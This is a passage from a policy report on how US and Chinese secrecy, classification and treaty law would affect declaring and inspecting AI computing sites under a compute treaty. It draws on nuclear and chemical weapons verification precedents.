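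Most of a compute declaration would not conflict with the Atomic Energy Act, because the number of chips at Lawrence Livermore does not reveal how a warhead works. The laboratory's weapons simulations contain that information, and a model trained on their results might too. The draft treaty's demand for complete training code would therefore conflict with the Act at the weapons laboratories, even if they could declare all their hardware.

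### Special access programmes

Special access programmes give some secrets more protection than their classification level provides. The heads of five departments (State, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice), the Director of National Intelligence, and their principal deputies can create these programmes. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary clearance rules are not enough. Only a small number of people then have access, and seniority alone does not entitle anyone to it. The existence of some programmes is itself classified.

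A special access programme does not legally prevent a declaration, because the President can still authorise one. But the people who compile the declaration may not know about a site the programme covers. A State Department official could certify in good faith that a list was complete when it left out a data centre. Even the Director of the Information Security Oversight Office may have to inspect the most sensitive programmes without staff.

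Under the order, agency heads must brief the National Security Advisor on any of their programmes if asked, so the Advisor or a designee is the most plausible person to check a declaration for missing sites. For Defense Department programmes, 10 U.S.C. § 119 also requires reports to congressional committees, although the Secretary can restrict the most sensitive reports to a few of their leaders. The members of Congress who receive these reports might notice an omission but could not say so publicly.

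### A secret cluster of 20,000 chips

Suppose the NSA has installed 20,000 Nvidia H100s in a new building on an Army base. A contractor runs the machines, and the agency uses them to train a model that translates and sorts intercepted phone calls. Officials have classified all the information that a treaty declaration would require. None of it is Restricted Data, so the President could release all of it.

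| Field | What it reveals | Main rules | Who could release it, besides the President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where to point satellites or send spies | Order's category for installations; § 3605 | NSA director |
| Chip count | How large a model the agency can train, and how fast | Order's category for capabilities; § 3605 | NSA director, with a disclosure-policy exception for China |
| Power capacity | A good estimate of the chip count | As for the chip count | As for the chip count |
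| Operator | A company whose staff a spy could recruit | Order's category for intelligence activities; § 3605 | NSA director |
| Use | Which communications the agency can read | § 3024(i); § 3605; criminal law on communications intelligence | Director of National Intelligence, after consulting the NSA |

The table assumes that the NSA made the original classification decisions. The directors' powers would also be narrower in a special access programme.

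Location is the hardest field to keep secret, because satellites can photograph a large building under construction. The secret may be the building's connection to the NSA rather than its location. If so, officials could declare a Defense Department data centre at the base without saying which part of the department uses it.

At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the site's 20,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training run on them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. If the United States left this site out of its declaration, China would lack information about a site that could break the treaty that quickly.

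Officials might think they could declare the power capacity and withhold the chip count. This would not work well, because anyone can estimate one from the other:

number of chips ≈ site power ÷ (server power per chip × overhead)

Nvidia gives a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other overheads might add 20 per cent, bringing the total to 1.53 kilowatts per chip and about 31 megawatts for the cluster. A Chinese analyst who saw "31 megawatts" in the declaration and guessed that the chips were H100s would divide by 1.53 kilowatts and get about 20,000 chips. A more cautious analyst might allow for 1.1 to 1.3 kilowatts per chip and an overhead of 10 to 40 per cent, which gives a range of roughly 17,000 to 26,000 chips and is close enough for most intelligence purposes.

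Estimating a facility's chip count from its power depends heavily on knowing the type of chip. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer drew about 30 megawatts in a public speed test, with about 44,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. An analyst who assumed H100s would have guessed fewer than half the actual number of processors. Spare electrical capacity would instead make the estimate too high. Officials who want to declare the power but protect the count should therefore withhold the chip type too, although purchase records might reveal it.

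The NSA made the same inference about its data centre in Utah when a newspaper asked the city of Bluffdale for the site's water records. The agency objected that someone could use the records to work out its computing power, since the water cools the machines. A state committee ordered the city to release them in 2014. The case suggests that officials would consider power capacity as sensitive as a chip count, but that they cannot always control the information a local utility holds.

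The operator field is less of a problem. The declaration could name the Defense Department and omit the contractor, as long as the treaty accepted a government department as responsible for the figures.

Use is by far the most sensitive field. Declaring it as "language processing" would probably do little harm, but the training code and data could show which languages and networks the agency had managed to intercept. 18 U.S.C. § 798 makes it a crime to give classified information about communications intelligence to anyone not authorized to receive it by the President or by an agency head the President has designated. The government is also creating new classified information about what models can do. A June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models.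 A treaty form that asked for test results could therefore be asking for classified information, even about a private company's model.

Officials can leave details of a computer's hardware unclassified even when its work is secret. The El Capitan supercomputer runs classified weapons simulations, yet the government has published its location, operator, processor count, power use and general purpose. An intelligence agency has stronger reasons to hide its machines than a weapons laboratory that wants to recruit scientists and deter rivals. But El Capitan makes it hard to argue that the law requires secrecy about every computer that handles classified information.

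### What the government leaves off its own lists

The government would need a list of its computing sites before it could declare them. Its ordinary inventories would not be enough, because they have special rules for national security systems. These include systems used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons, and others that hold classified information.

A 2014 statute required agencies to report their data centres to the White House budget office, but it allowed the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to waive its requirements for any national security system, provided they told Congress. The budget office's April 2025 rules on government use of AI require most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, and they do not cover AI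 in national security systems.

These exemptions would not prevent a declaration, because they limit what agencies must report domestically and do not address what the President may tell another government. They do, however, rule out using a public inventory as a starting point. An inventory of AI uses would be a poor starting point anyway, since an agency can run dozens of uses on one cluster, or rent computing from a company and own no chips.

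The NSA may have a better list. According to Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a memorandum of 12 June 2026 made the NSA the National Manager for the cybersecurity of national security systems across the government and rescinded earlier cybersecurity directives. One of those directives, from 2022, had told agencies to identify their national security systems. It is unclear how much of that work survives, or whether anyone has counted the chips in these systems.

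### Two attempts to release nuclear numbers

The United States has twice tried to release secret totals of its most sensitive weapons, first in a confidential exchange with Russia. On 28 September 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of nuclear warheads and weapons material. Much of it was Restricted Data, military nuclear data protected by the Atomic Energy Act, so the United States could not send it without an agreement for cooperation. A week later, Clinton signed a defence bill that added the 1994 provision on sharing such data to verify treaties and account for warheads.

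The two presidents repeated their commitment in May 1995, and American officials gave Russia a draft agreement that summer. Russia broke off the talks before the end of the year, apparently because it had not settled its own policy on releasing the data, and the exchange never took place. Congress had quickly removed a serious obstacle in American law once the President wanted the exchange, but it could do nothing about Russia's reluctance.

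The United States made the second attempt alone. On 3 May 2010 the Defense Department announced that the country had 5,113 warheads in its stockpile on 30 September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. It also published the totals for earlier years, including about 11,000 for 1994, the year of the agreement with Yeltsin. The warhead total was former Restricted Data, which the Defense and Energy departments can declassify together. Once declassified, it could be released without an agreement for cooperation, so publishing it was legally simpler under the Atomic Energy Act than sharing it with Russia in confidence.

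That oddity would affect an AI treaty only where nuclear information was involved. The President could confidentially declare ordinary classified facts, such as the NSA's chip count, without a special agreement under the Act.

The release was also much narrower than a treaty declaration. Officials published the national warhead total but kept the number of each type and their storage locations secret. A comparable AI figure would be the total computing capacity of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. China would learn something useful from such a total, but inspectors could not check it without knowing which sites it covered.

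Publishing the size of the US nuclear stockpile once did not commit the government to publishing it again. In 2019 the first Trump administration refused to declassify the total for 2018. The Biden administration resumed publication in October 2021, reporting 3,750 warheads as of September 2020, and in July 2024 it reported 3,748 as of September 2023. A binding duty to declare AI facilities would remove this freedom to stop, unless the treaty let a state leave out the sites it considered most sensitive.

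## The national security exclusion in US nuclear safeguards

The United States has accepted international inspection of some of its nuclear sites since 1980, but the agreement lets it exclude activities of "direct national security significance". Using this national security exclusion therefore does not breach the agreement, whereas a president who refused a chemical weapons inspection under section 307 would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty could contain a similar exclusion, and American officials would probably ask for one.

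### The voluntary offer

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons. Its other members must forgo them and accept safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. During the negotiations, countries without nuclear weapons feared that only their own nuclear power industries would bear the cost of inspections and risk losing trade secrets. President Johnson promised in 1967 that the United States would accept the same safeguards, except on activities of direct national security significance. His promise helped bring West Germany and Japan into the treaty.

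The United States and the IAEA signed the resulting agreement, known as the voluntary offer, in 1977, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/288, *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*. The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The United States can remove a facility from the list at any time. If the facility is under inspection, the United States must give notice first unless the circumstances are exceptional.

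Joe Biden told the Senate in 2004 that the US safeguards offer was "more symbolic than real" (Congressional Record, *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2004). Until 1994, the IAEA had applied safeguards to only two power reactors and two fuel plants out of 250 eligible facilities. From 1993, inspectors came only at the United States' request, mainly to document its handling of surplus weapons material.

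### What the Additional Protocol added

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons, partly at places near the sites they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations and lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared locations. The United States signed its own version in June 1998, accepting the model's full text and adding two rights for itself.

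Article 1.b lets the United States exclude from the protocol anything that would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to associated locations and information. Article 1.c lets it use managed access to protect the same things. The agreed measures, such as covering computers or admitting a single inspector, resemble those in the CWC. The protocol does not define "direct national security significance", and the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) claims that the United States has sole discretion to decide what qualifies.

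The US ambassador to the IAEA, Kenneth Brill, made the same claim in an April 2002 letter to the agency's head. He wrote that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both rights and would not have to justify its decisions to anyone. It would declare only unclassified activities, and only where it could give inspectors enough access to check the declaration. It would also bar them from taking environmental samples at any current or former nuclear weapons plant. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) noted that the IAEA had not replied and that committee staff found no sign of a negative reaction in Vienna.

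The IAEA has no right to question American officials' decisions to use the national security exclusion, so only their own restraint keeps them from using it to avoid inconvenience. Linton Brooks, who ran the nuclear weapons complex, assured the committee that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption".

### How a site is declared or excluded

The procedure below combines the plans officials gave the Senate with information from the GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), which describes the first declaration.

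1. **Agency nomination.** The Energy Department collects information from its laboratories and weapons plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from the reactors and fuel plants it licenses, and the Commerce Department from other companies, such as uranium mines. The agency whose secrets are at stake decides whether to exclude a site, using principles that the Senate has seen only in classified form.
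2. **Vulnerability assessment.** Security staff work out what an inspector could learn at a sensitive site. If managed access would protect its secrets, the agency can declare the site. If not, the agency excludes it. At the Energy Department's laboratories, each site manager certifies that the assessment is complete and the site is ready for inspectors.
3. **Interagency review.** Commerce merges the contributions into one document, and the other agencies, including the Defense Department, check it for secrets.
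4. **Notice to Congress.** The President sends Congress the draft 60 days before it goes to the IAEA. Congress can block the addition of a site by passing a joint resolution on national security grounds.
5. **Submission.** The United States sends the declaration to the IAEA and updates it every year.

Every review is meant to find sites that should come off the list. The President could order an agency to declare a site it had held back, but no one else is responsible for checking whether an agency has excluded too much. Congress receives an explanation when a declared site is removed from the list for security reasons, but not when an agency never proposes a site.

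The Defense Department planned to rely mostly on the national security exclusion. Mark Esper, then a Defense Department official, told the committee that the department expected to use managed access only at sites the Energy Department had declared. If the Defense Department treated its data centres the same way, an AI declaration would include very few of them.

### Ratification and the 2006 statute

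The Senate consented to the protocol on 31 March 2004 with two conditions and eight understandings, compared with 28 conditions for the CWC. Before ratifying, the President had to certify that within 180 days agencies would issue rules on using the exclusion, train staff at sensitive declared sites, and finish their vulnerability assessments. The committee was worried because officials had carried out only ten assessments, in 1999 and 2000, and had since abandoned the assumptions behind them.

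The understandings made Brill's letter the basis for carrying out the protocol and kept Restricted Data out of the protocol. Another understanding repeated the CWC condition on leaks of business information, but without the threat to withhold dues.

The Senate probably asked for less partly because the treaty text already protected American secrets. The protocol also placed no limits on American weapons, and officials told senators to expect hardly any inspections. An AI treaty that restricted American programmes would meet more resistance, even with the same exclusion.

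Congress passed the implementing statute in December 2006. According to the GAO, it bars the declaration from including classified information, Restricted Data, or information of direct national security significance about Defense or Energy Department sites. The protocol had only allowed the United States to leave this information out. Under classification law, the President could include the National Security Agency's chip count in a confidential declaration without declassifying it first. A similar statute for AI would remove that option.

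The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it. The United States submitted its first declaration to the IAEA on 3 July, two days before the deadline. The GAO described the draft declaration as covering hundreds of civilian facilities and activities, but no exact official count appears to be public.

### The accidental publication of 2009

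The Government Printing Office posted the 266-page draft on its website on 7 May 2009, while Congress was reviewing it. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, found it on 1 June, and the press reported it the next day. The office took the document down and recalled the printed copies, but other websites still had it in October.

The GAO blamed every office that had handled the draft. The Energy Department and the NRC had marked their contributions "Official Use Only". The IAEA's software then labelled the merged document "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", a marking with no legal force in the United States, and nobody added an American one. The State Department called the contents "Sensitive but Unclassified", a phrase that several officials in Congress did not understand. White House staff passed the draft on without saying that Congress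 should not print it.

The House parliamentarian read the covering message, concluded that an unclassified document could be published, and ordered it printed. A House clerk had doubts, so she locked the draft in a safe and consulted four offices. One of them, the IAEA's New York office, correctly told her that each country decides whether to publish its own declaration. She then sent the draft to the printers, who checked the page numbers and format but not the contents.

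The draft contained no classified information, but it gave the building and vault numbers for the highly enriched uranium stored at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, along with a partial floor plan. Senator Christopher Bond called it "a virtual treasure map for terrorists", according to The Washington Times (2009). David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told the newspaper that the release was "probably more embarrassing than dangerous".

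The GAO's findings mostly support Albright. Officials at Energy, Commerce and the NRC saw no damage to national security from the document's release, and much of the information was already public. But they had made no formal assessment, and they were not neutral, because their own agencies had cleared the document. They also said that putting so much information in one place had made it sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO* calls it surprising that the auditors accepted this claim about a release that did no harm.

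The leak did little damage because agencies had already removed their secrets from the draft. This is a good practical argument for exclusion. Publishing a list that included secret data centres would have been far worse, though officials might have handled such a list more carefully, since the White House sends classified documents to Congress by a separate route. The leak came from the step that let Congress check the draft for secrets, whereas the Senate's conditions on leaks are aimed at foreign inspectors.

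Officials at the State and Energy departments also worried that other countries could study the published list for gaps and press the IAEA to inspect American sites more thoroughly, which would take inspectors away from countries such as Iran. Under an AI treaty, China would receive the American declaration so that it could look for gaps.

### Exclusion and refusal compared

| | Exclusion under the nuclear protocol | Refusal under section 307 |
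|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty text that the other party accepted | A US statute passed after ratification |
| When it operates | Usually before the declaration, but also when inspectors request access | When inspectors request access |
| Who decides | The agency concerned, subject to the President | The President |
| Who sees it | Often nobody outside the US government | The treaty body and the state that requested the inspection |
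| Does it violate the treaty? | No | Yes |

A refusal damages confidence in a particular site. The other side knows which building the President has closed, so it can compare his decision with its own intelligence and pursue a specific complaint. Because a refusal is public and unlawful, presidents have good reason to avoid it.

Excluding sites damages confidence in the whole declaration because foreign readers cannot tell how many it omits, and an agency can exclude another without diplomatic consequences. Even if tracking AI chips from the factory revealed how many were missing from the declaration, it would not show where they were or how they were being used.

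Exclusion is still more honest, because China would know about the right to exclude facilities before it signed and could insist on having the same one, instead of discovering an American statute afterwards. But the nuclear version also allows refusals. Biden described it as a "trump card" that let the United States leave out a facility, withhold information, or deny or halt an inspection. An AI treaty that copied it would make refusals like those under section 307 lawful.

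### When the United States and China are the states under inspection

Other countries have tolerated the American exclusion because IAEA safeguards exist mainly to catch states that break a promise not to build nuclear weapons, a promise the United States never made. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee said the IAEA had little to discover in the country. The administration told the committee that in a nuclear-weapon state, the protocol was not meant to check whether a declaration was complete. According to Arms Control Today, Susan Burk of the State Department argued that inspections in the United States served a "political purpose" by showing support for the safeguards system.

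This reasoning works for nuclear safeguards because the NPT doesn't forbid anything done at the excluded sites. It would fail for an AI treaty that bound the United States and China to the same limits. If the United States could exclude an intelligence cluster like the one imagined earlier, China would have to trust that nobody had used it for a forbidden training run. The United States would have to extend the same trust to China's excluded sites.

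The treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals are a closer precedent. Under the stronger ones, each side declared the number, type and location of all the weapons the treaty limited, including those at its bases, and inspected the other's. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in these systems, but found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. An AI treaty with a broad exclusion would have the same weakness. However, the two sides were already tracking each other's weapons by satellite, so declaring a missile base probably gave away less than declaring a secret data centre would.

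There is still a case for a temporary exclusion. Baker observed that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommended starting with a limited system for AI that states could expand later. A first agreement could cover civilian data centres and exclude military and intelligence sites. Such an agreement might persuade other countries to accept inspections, as Johnson's offer did.

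Negotiators could make a permanent exclusion consistent with the treaty's limits by exempting military and intelligence AI from them. Activity at the excluded sites would then be permitted, as in the nuclear case. But the treaty would not restrict the programmes that each government probably fears most in the other.

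## Chinese secrecy law and who can authorise disclosure

Beijing would have less legal reason than Washington to insist on an exclusion clause. Chinese secrecy law protects more information than American classification does, and it binds private companies as well as officials. But officials can lift almost every restriction by approving a disclosure, and no independent legislature or court could stop them. It is less clear which officials would have to approve, because the civilian ministries and the armed forces control their secrets separately and share a superior only at the top of the Communist Party.

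### What counts as a state secret

The Law on Guarding State Secrets dates from 1988. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese laws between the congress's short annual sessions, last revised it in February 2024. Article 13 covers seven categories of information whose disclosure could harm national security or interests:

1. major decisions on state affairs
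2. national defence and the activities of the armed forces
3. diplomacy, and anything China has promised foreigners to keep secret
4. economic and social development
5. science and technology
6. national security work and criminal investigations
7. anything else that the national secrecy authority designates

A military or intelligence data centre could fit several of these categories. The fourth and seventh are broad enough to cover a commercial one too, because the law, unlike the American rule, does not require the government to own or control the information. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database that gave the locations of more than 30,000 Chinese oil and gas wells. He said officials had classified it only after he arranged its sale. A list of data centres would be a similar document.

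The third category could help an AI treaty. If the United States gave China a declaration in confidence, the declaration could become a Chinese state secret, and a Chinese official who leaked it would commit an offence. Chinese intelligence agencies could still use the declaration themselves.

The law has three grades of secrecy.

| Grade | Harm from a leak | Usual maximum period | Who may classify |
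|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (*juemi*) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies |
| Highly secret (*jimi*) | Serious | 20 years | The same, and bodies of larger cities |
| Secret (*mimi*) | Some | 10 years | The same, and bodies of larger cities |

These bodies can also delegate the power to classify. The head of each body, or someone the head appoints, decides what to classify using a catalogue of secrets for that field. The Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the armed forces, writes the military catalogues. The national secrecy authority writes the others, alone or with the ministry concerned. The secrecy authority's 2025 classification rules bar officials from choosing a higher or lower grade than the catalogue gives. The catalogues can be secret too, so a foreign negotiator may be unable to find out whether they include chip counts.

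The 2025 rules also forbid officials from classifying anything that is already lawfully public or whose spread they cannot control. This is a reasonable argument for declaring the location of a large building that satellites can photograph. But harmless facts can become secret when combined, as they can in the United States. If combined data reaches a certain precision or scale and no catalogue covers it, the body holding it must first protect it and then ask the central ministry for that field to decide. A national list of AI facilities would almost certainly go through this process.

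Article 64 defines a work secret as information that is not a state secret but would cause "certain adverse effects" if it leaked. Under the 2024 implementing regulations, each central body lists its own work secrets and files the list with the secrecy authority. Foreign companies worried that this category would apply to them, but Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that it applies mainly to government staff. A ministry might treat the size of its computing cluster as a work secret, and its staff could then face discipline for disclosing it without permission. The ministry itself could presumably release the figure.

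### How a secret may leave the country

Before 2024, the law required a body that wanted to give a state secret to foreigners to get approval from the responsible national or provincial department and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The revised Article 37 requires only that the body follow "relevant state provisions". Under the implementing regulations, the body must review and assess the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement and make sure the recipient keeps to it. Neither text names the official who gives final approval. Both also cover disclosure to a foreign organisation's office inside China, so an AI treaty body could not avoid the procedure by receiving the declaration in Beijing.

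Suppose the industry ministry has to compile China's declaration, and another ministry runs a secret cluster. The industry ministry needs the other's consent even to learn the chip count, unless a superior body expands who may know it. A declaration that includes the count is also secret, because officials must classify any summary of classified material. If the count is top secret, nobody may carry the declaration abroad unless the state has made a special rule.

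These rules still allow a declaration, because the ministry that classified the count, or its superior, can declassify it early. Formal publication also counts as declassification if a body decides to publish something it had kept secret. Without approval, the same disclosure could be a serious crime under the Criminal Law, which punishes anyone who illegally gives state secrets to a foreign organisation. The maximum sentence in the gravest cases is death, so an official compiling a declaration would want written approval.

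### Four other laws

Four other sets of rules could apply to a compute declaration or to the inspectors who check it. Each binds at least some state bodies as well as companies and individuals.

| Law | Whom it binds | Who can approve an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | State bodies, companies and individuals; the CMC makes the rules for military data | The cyberspace regulator or another competent authority |
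| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | State bodies, companies and individuals, including foreigners | No approval procedure, but authorised disclosure is not illegal |
| Military Facilities Protection Law (revised 2021) | Everyone outside the unit that runs the site, including civilian officials | The military authorities |
| Critical information infrastructure regulations (2021) | Operators, including state bodies, and anyone who tests their systems | The cyberspace regulator, the police ministry, the sector's regulator or the operator |

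The Data Security Law restricts exports of "important data", which later regulations define as data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A company normally needs a security assessment by the cyberspace regulator before it sends such data abroad. If chip counts were important data, a cloud company would normally need this assessment before sending them to a treaty body. It is less clear whether a ministry filing the national declaration would need one too.

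Article 36 of the Data Security Law would probably not apply to an international inspectorate that only checks declarations. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authority. It would apply, for example, if a US agency investigating a Chinese company asked the company directly for its chip records. A company that complied without approval could be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000. An inspectorate that could investigate and punish companies might also be covered. But an AI treaty could itself supply the grounds for approval, because the authority must handle foreign requests under China's laws and treaties, or on the basis of reciprocity.

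The Counter-Espionage Law is a greater danger to the people involved. The 2023 revision extended it beyond state secrets and intelligence to any other documents or data "related to national security and interests", and it covers foreigners with no connection to a spy agency. An inspector who asked questions beyond the treaty's mandate might break this law. Inspectors could have immunity, because the 2023 Foreign Relations Law grants it to officials of international organisations where a treaty or Chinese law provides for it. The Chinese engineers answering their questions would have no such immunity, and might say as little as possible unless the government told them clearly what they could discuss.

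The Military Facilities Protection Law lists military information infrastructure among the facilities it protects, so it should cover a data centre that the armed forces use directly. Outsiders may not enter, photograph, measure or describe the most sensitive sites without permission from the military authorities. At less sensitive sites, the unit in charge can give permission. A civilian ministry therefore could not bring inspectors to a military data centre on its own authority. Similarly, under the secrecy law, nobody may open a closed civilian site without approval from the department concerned.

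Critical information infrastructure means networks and systems whose failure or leaks could seriously endanger national security or the public. It can include government systems and large cloud platforms. Nobody may probe such a system for weaknesses, or do anything else that might endanger it, without authorisation. Counting chips should be harmless, but an operator could object if inspectors wanted to connect a monitoring device or read the chips' logs, which are the methods that would reveal most about how a data centre is used.

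### How China makes and applies a treaty

Under the 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, the State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates and concludes treaties. The Foreign Ministry and any other ministry concerned prepare the draft. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress then decides whether to ratify the treaty if the parties have agreed to require ratification or if its terms differ from Chinese law. The President carries out the committee's decision. An AI treaty that made disclosure compulsory would probably meet both conditions.

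A simple exchange of figures might not need the Standing Committee's approval. The State Council can approve some agreements itself, and a ministry can sign agreements within its own powers, although it must refer important questions to a higher authority. China therefore has something like the American executive agreement, and could use it to exchange chip counts without ratification.

The 1990 law does not mention the Central Military Commission (CMC). The Foreign Relations Law gives the CMC its own role in international military exchanges, and the State Council does not command the CMC. The Premier could therefore sign a treaty covering military data centres but could not order the armed forces to supply the figures. Xi Jinping could give that order because he chairs the CMC and leads the Party.

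The Party makes the main decisions before the formal procedure ends. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report to the Party's Central Committee before concluding treaties that involve vital national interests, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The Party also leads secrecy work, which the 2024 revision wrote into the secrecy law for the first time, as an official explained in *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024).

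According to a Korean commentary on the 1990 treaty law, ratification is largely a formality because the NPC has no institutional opposition, though officials do seem to follow the procedure. Yet the NPC has never approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996 and the government later submitted for ratification. The leadership is most likely waiting for the United States, which has not ratified the treaty either. The legislature can give the leadership a convenient reason for delay even when it is not an obstacle.

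Chinese law has no general rule that treaties override statutes, and the secrecy law has no clause giving them priority. The Foreign Relations Law requires China to carry out its treaties in good faith but adds that treaties must not contravene the constitution. In an opinion on the 2023 draft of that law, the NPC's constitutional lawyers noted that no earlier law had stated how treaties relate to the constitution.

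Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law, which matters more to inspectors, bars applying a treaty in ways that harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. Officials could cite it to withhold a declaration or close a site to inspectors, much as an American president could cite section 307. Article 31 is even vaguer, because it does not specify who decides and is not limited to inspections. It would not excuse a breach under international law, because China has been a party since 1997 to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars states from using domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

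China could probably file a declaration without amending the secrecy law, because the law already allows approved disclosure. Binding private companies would require new legislation or regulations. The Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan lists 34 bills for consideration, none on secrecy or treaty procedure. It puts AI legislation among projects that still need research and drafting, but allows extra bills on national security and foreign affairs when the Party's decisions require them.

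### Who decides in each country

| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | NPC Standing Committee, after the Party leadership |
| Bind private companies | Both houses of Congress, then agency rules | NPC Standing Committee or State Council |
| Release a civilian secret | The agency that classified it, or the President | The body that classified it, or its superior |
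| Release a military secret | Defence officials under the disclosure policy, or the President | The military authorities under the CMC |
| Admit inspectors to a private site | The owner, or a judge who issues a warrant | Officials, under whatever rules the government makes |

China has no equivalent of the US senators who demanded conditions in return for their votes on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its government would not need a judge's permission to enter a data centre, since Chinese police issue their own search warrants even in criminal cases. A company could complain to officials but would have little chance of keeping inspectors out once the leadership had decided to admit them, and Chinese courts do not hear lawsuits against acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

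The leadership can therefore authorise disclosure quickly once it wants to. In 2022, for example, Beijing let American inspectors examine the audit papers of Chinese companies after years of refusing.

China can reverse a decision to disclose as easily as it can make one. Formal withdrawal from a treaty follows the same procedure as joining it, so the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would have to vote on withdrawal if it had approved the treaty. But officials would not need a vote to stop approving visits or to raise the classification of next year's figures. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, without a vote in its legislature. An American president can stop cooperating almost as fast, but statutes and courts would make it harder to cancel private companies' reporting duties.

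### How far an order from the top would reach

Many scholars of Chinese politics would doubt that a decision by the leadership is enough to ensure disclosure. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied large energy projects in *Policy Making in China* (1988) and found that ministries and provinces of equal rank could not give each other orders. They had to bargain, and could delay or reshape what the leaders wanted. Lieberthal later called this "fragmented authoritarianism".

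The secrecy rules can also cause delay. If two bodies disagree about whether a fact is secret, or how secret it is, they must apply the highest grade either claims until someone settles the dispute. Officials can face discipline for classifying too much, but also for failing to classify something or for declassifying it wrongly. Most would probably see a leak to foreigners as a greater risk to their careers than overclassification, and wait for clear instructions.

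Military resistance is harder to document. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, and the Foreign Ministry took twelve days to confirm it. Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued in *Foreign Affairs* that year that the armed forces had probably acted without consulting important parts of the foreign policy bureaucracy. The episode fits the legal division between the State Council and the CMC, but the top leaders may have known about the test and chosen not to tell their diplomats.

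Xi has since tightened his control. In 2016 he abolished the army's four powerful general departments and put their work directly under the CMC. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including a CMC vice-chairman. Few commanders would now openly refuse an order to declare a data centre. The purges also suggest that Xi does not trust what his officers tell him. An officer who fears investigation has a motive to hide equipment that his unit should not have bought.

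The scholars' evidence therefore casts more doubt on the accuracy of a Chinese declaration than on the leadership's power to order one. The leaders could approve the treaty in weeks, but they would still depend on ministries, provinces, state companies and military units to report their chips accurately. American officials would also depend on their own agencies, but a committee of Congress or an auditor like the GAO might find what an agency had left out. In China the bodies that could check are all under the Party, and they rarely publish what they find about military or secret sites. If a site were missing from the Chinese list, the United States might be unable to tell whether the leadership had ordered the omission or had never known about the site.

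## What China has declared and opened under existing agreements

China has admitted foreign inspectors hundreds of times since 1997, mostly to chemical factories. In 2022 it opened company audit records that it had withheld for years on national security grounds. It has disclosed much less about its armed forces. It has accepted only narrow obligations in the nuclear field, where it has also stopped making one voluntary report.

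### Chemical factories and a military laboratory

The CWC required China to declare any plant that had made chemical weapons since 1946. Smithson wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that China declared some, and that inspectors visited and mothballed them within months of the treaty taking effect. China did not have to publish the details, because a government can require the OPCW to keep its declarations confidential.

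China was also ready to collect figures from its companies. The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before the treaty took effect. In contrast, American companies' declarations arrived three years late. By 2015 China had a quarter of all the industrial facilities declared worldwide, according to its own implementation report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*.

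The OPCW had made 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, more than in any other country. These figures come from *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a November 2025 white paper by China's State Council Information Office. But China probably has more than a thousand declared sites, and inspectors visited 28 industrial sites there in 2016, according to *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, a chapter of that year's Chinese report. At that rate, they would need more than 35 years to visit each site once.

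Another 107 of the 467 inspections by the end of 2016 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War. China has good reason to welcome these visits, since the treaty obliges Japan to pay for destroying the weapons. In 2024 it received members of the OPCW's Executive Council at the Haerbaling destruction site (OPCW, 2024). China complains that Japan has still not given it complete and accurate information about where the weapons are, and demands a full declaration.

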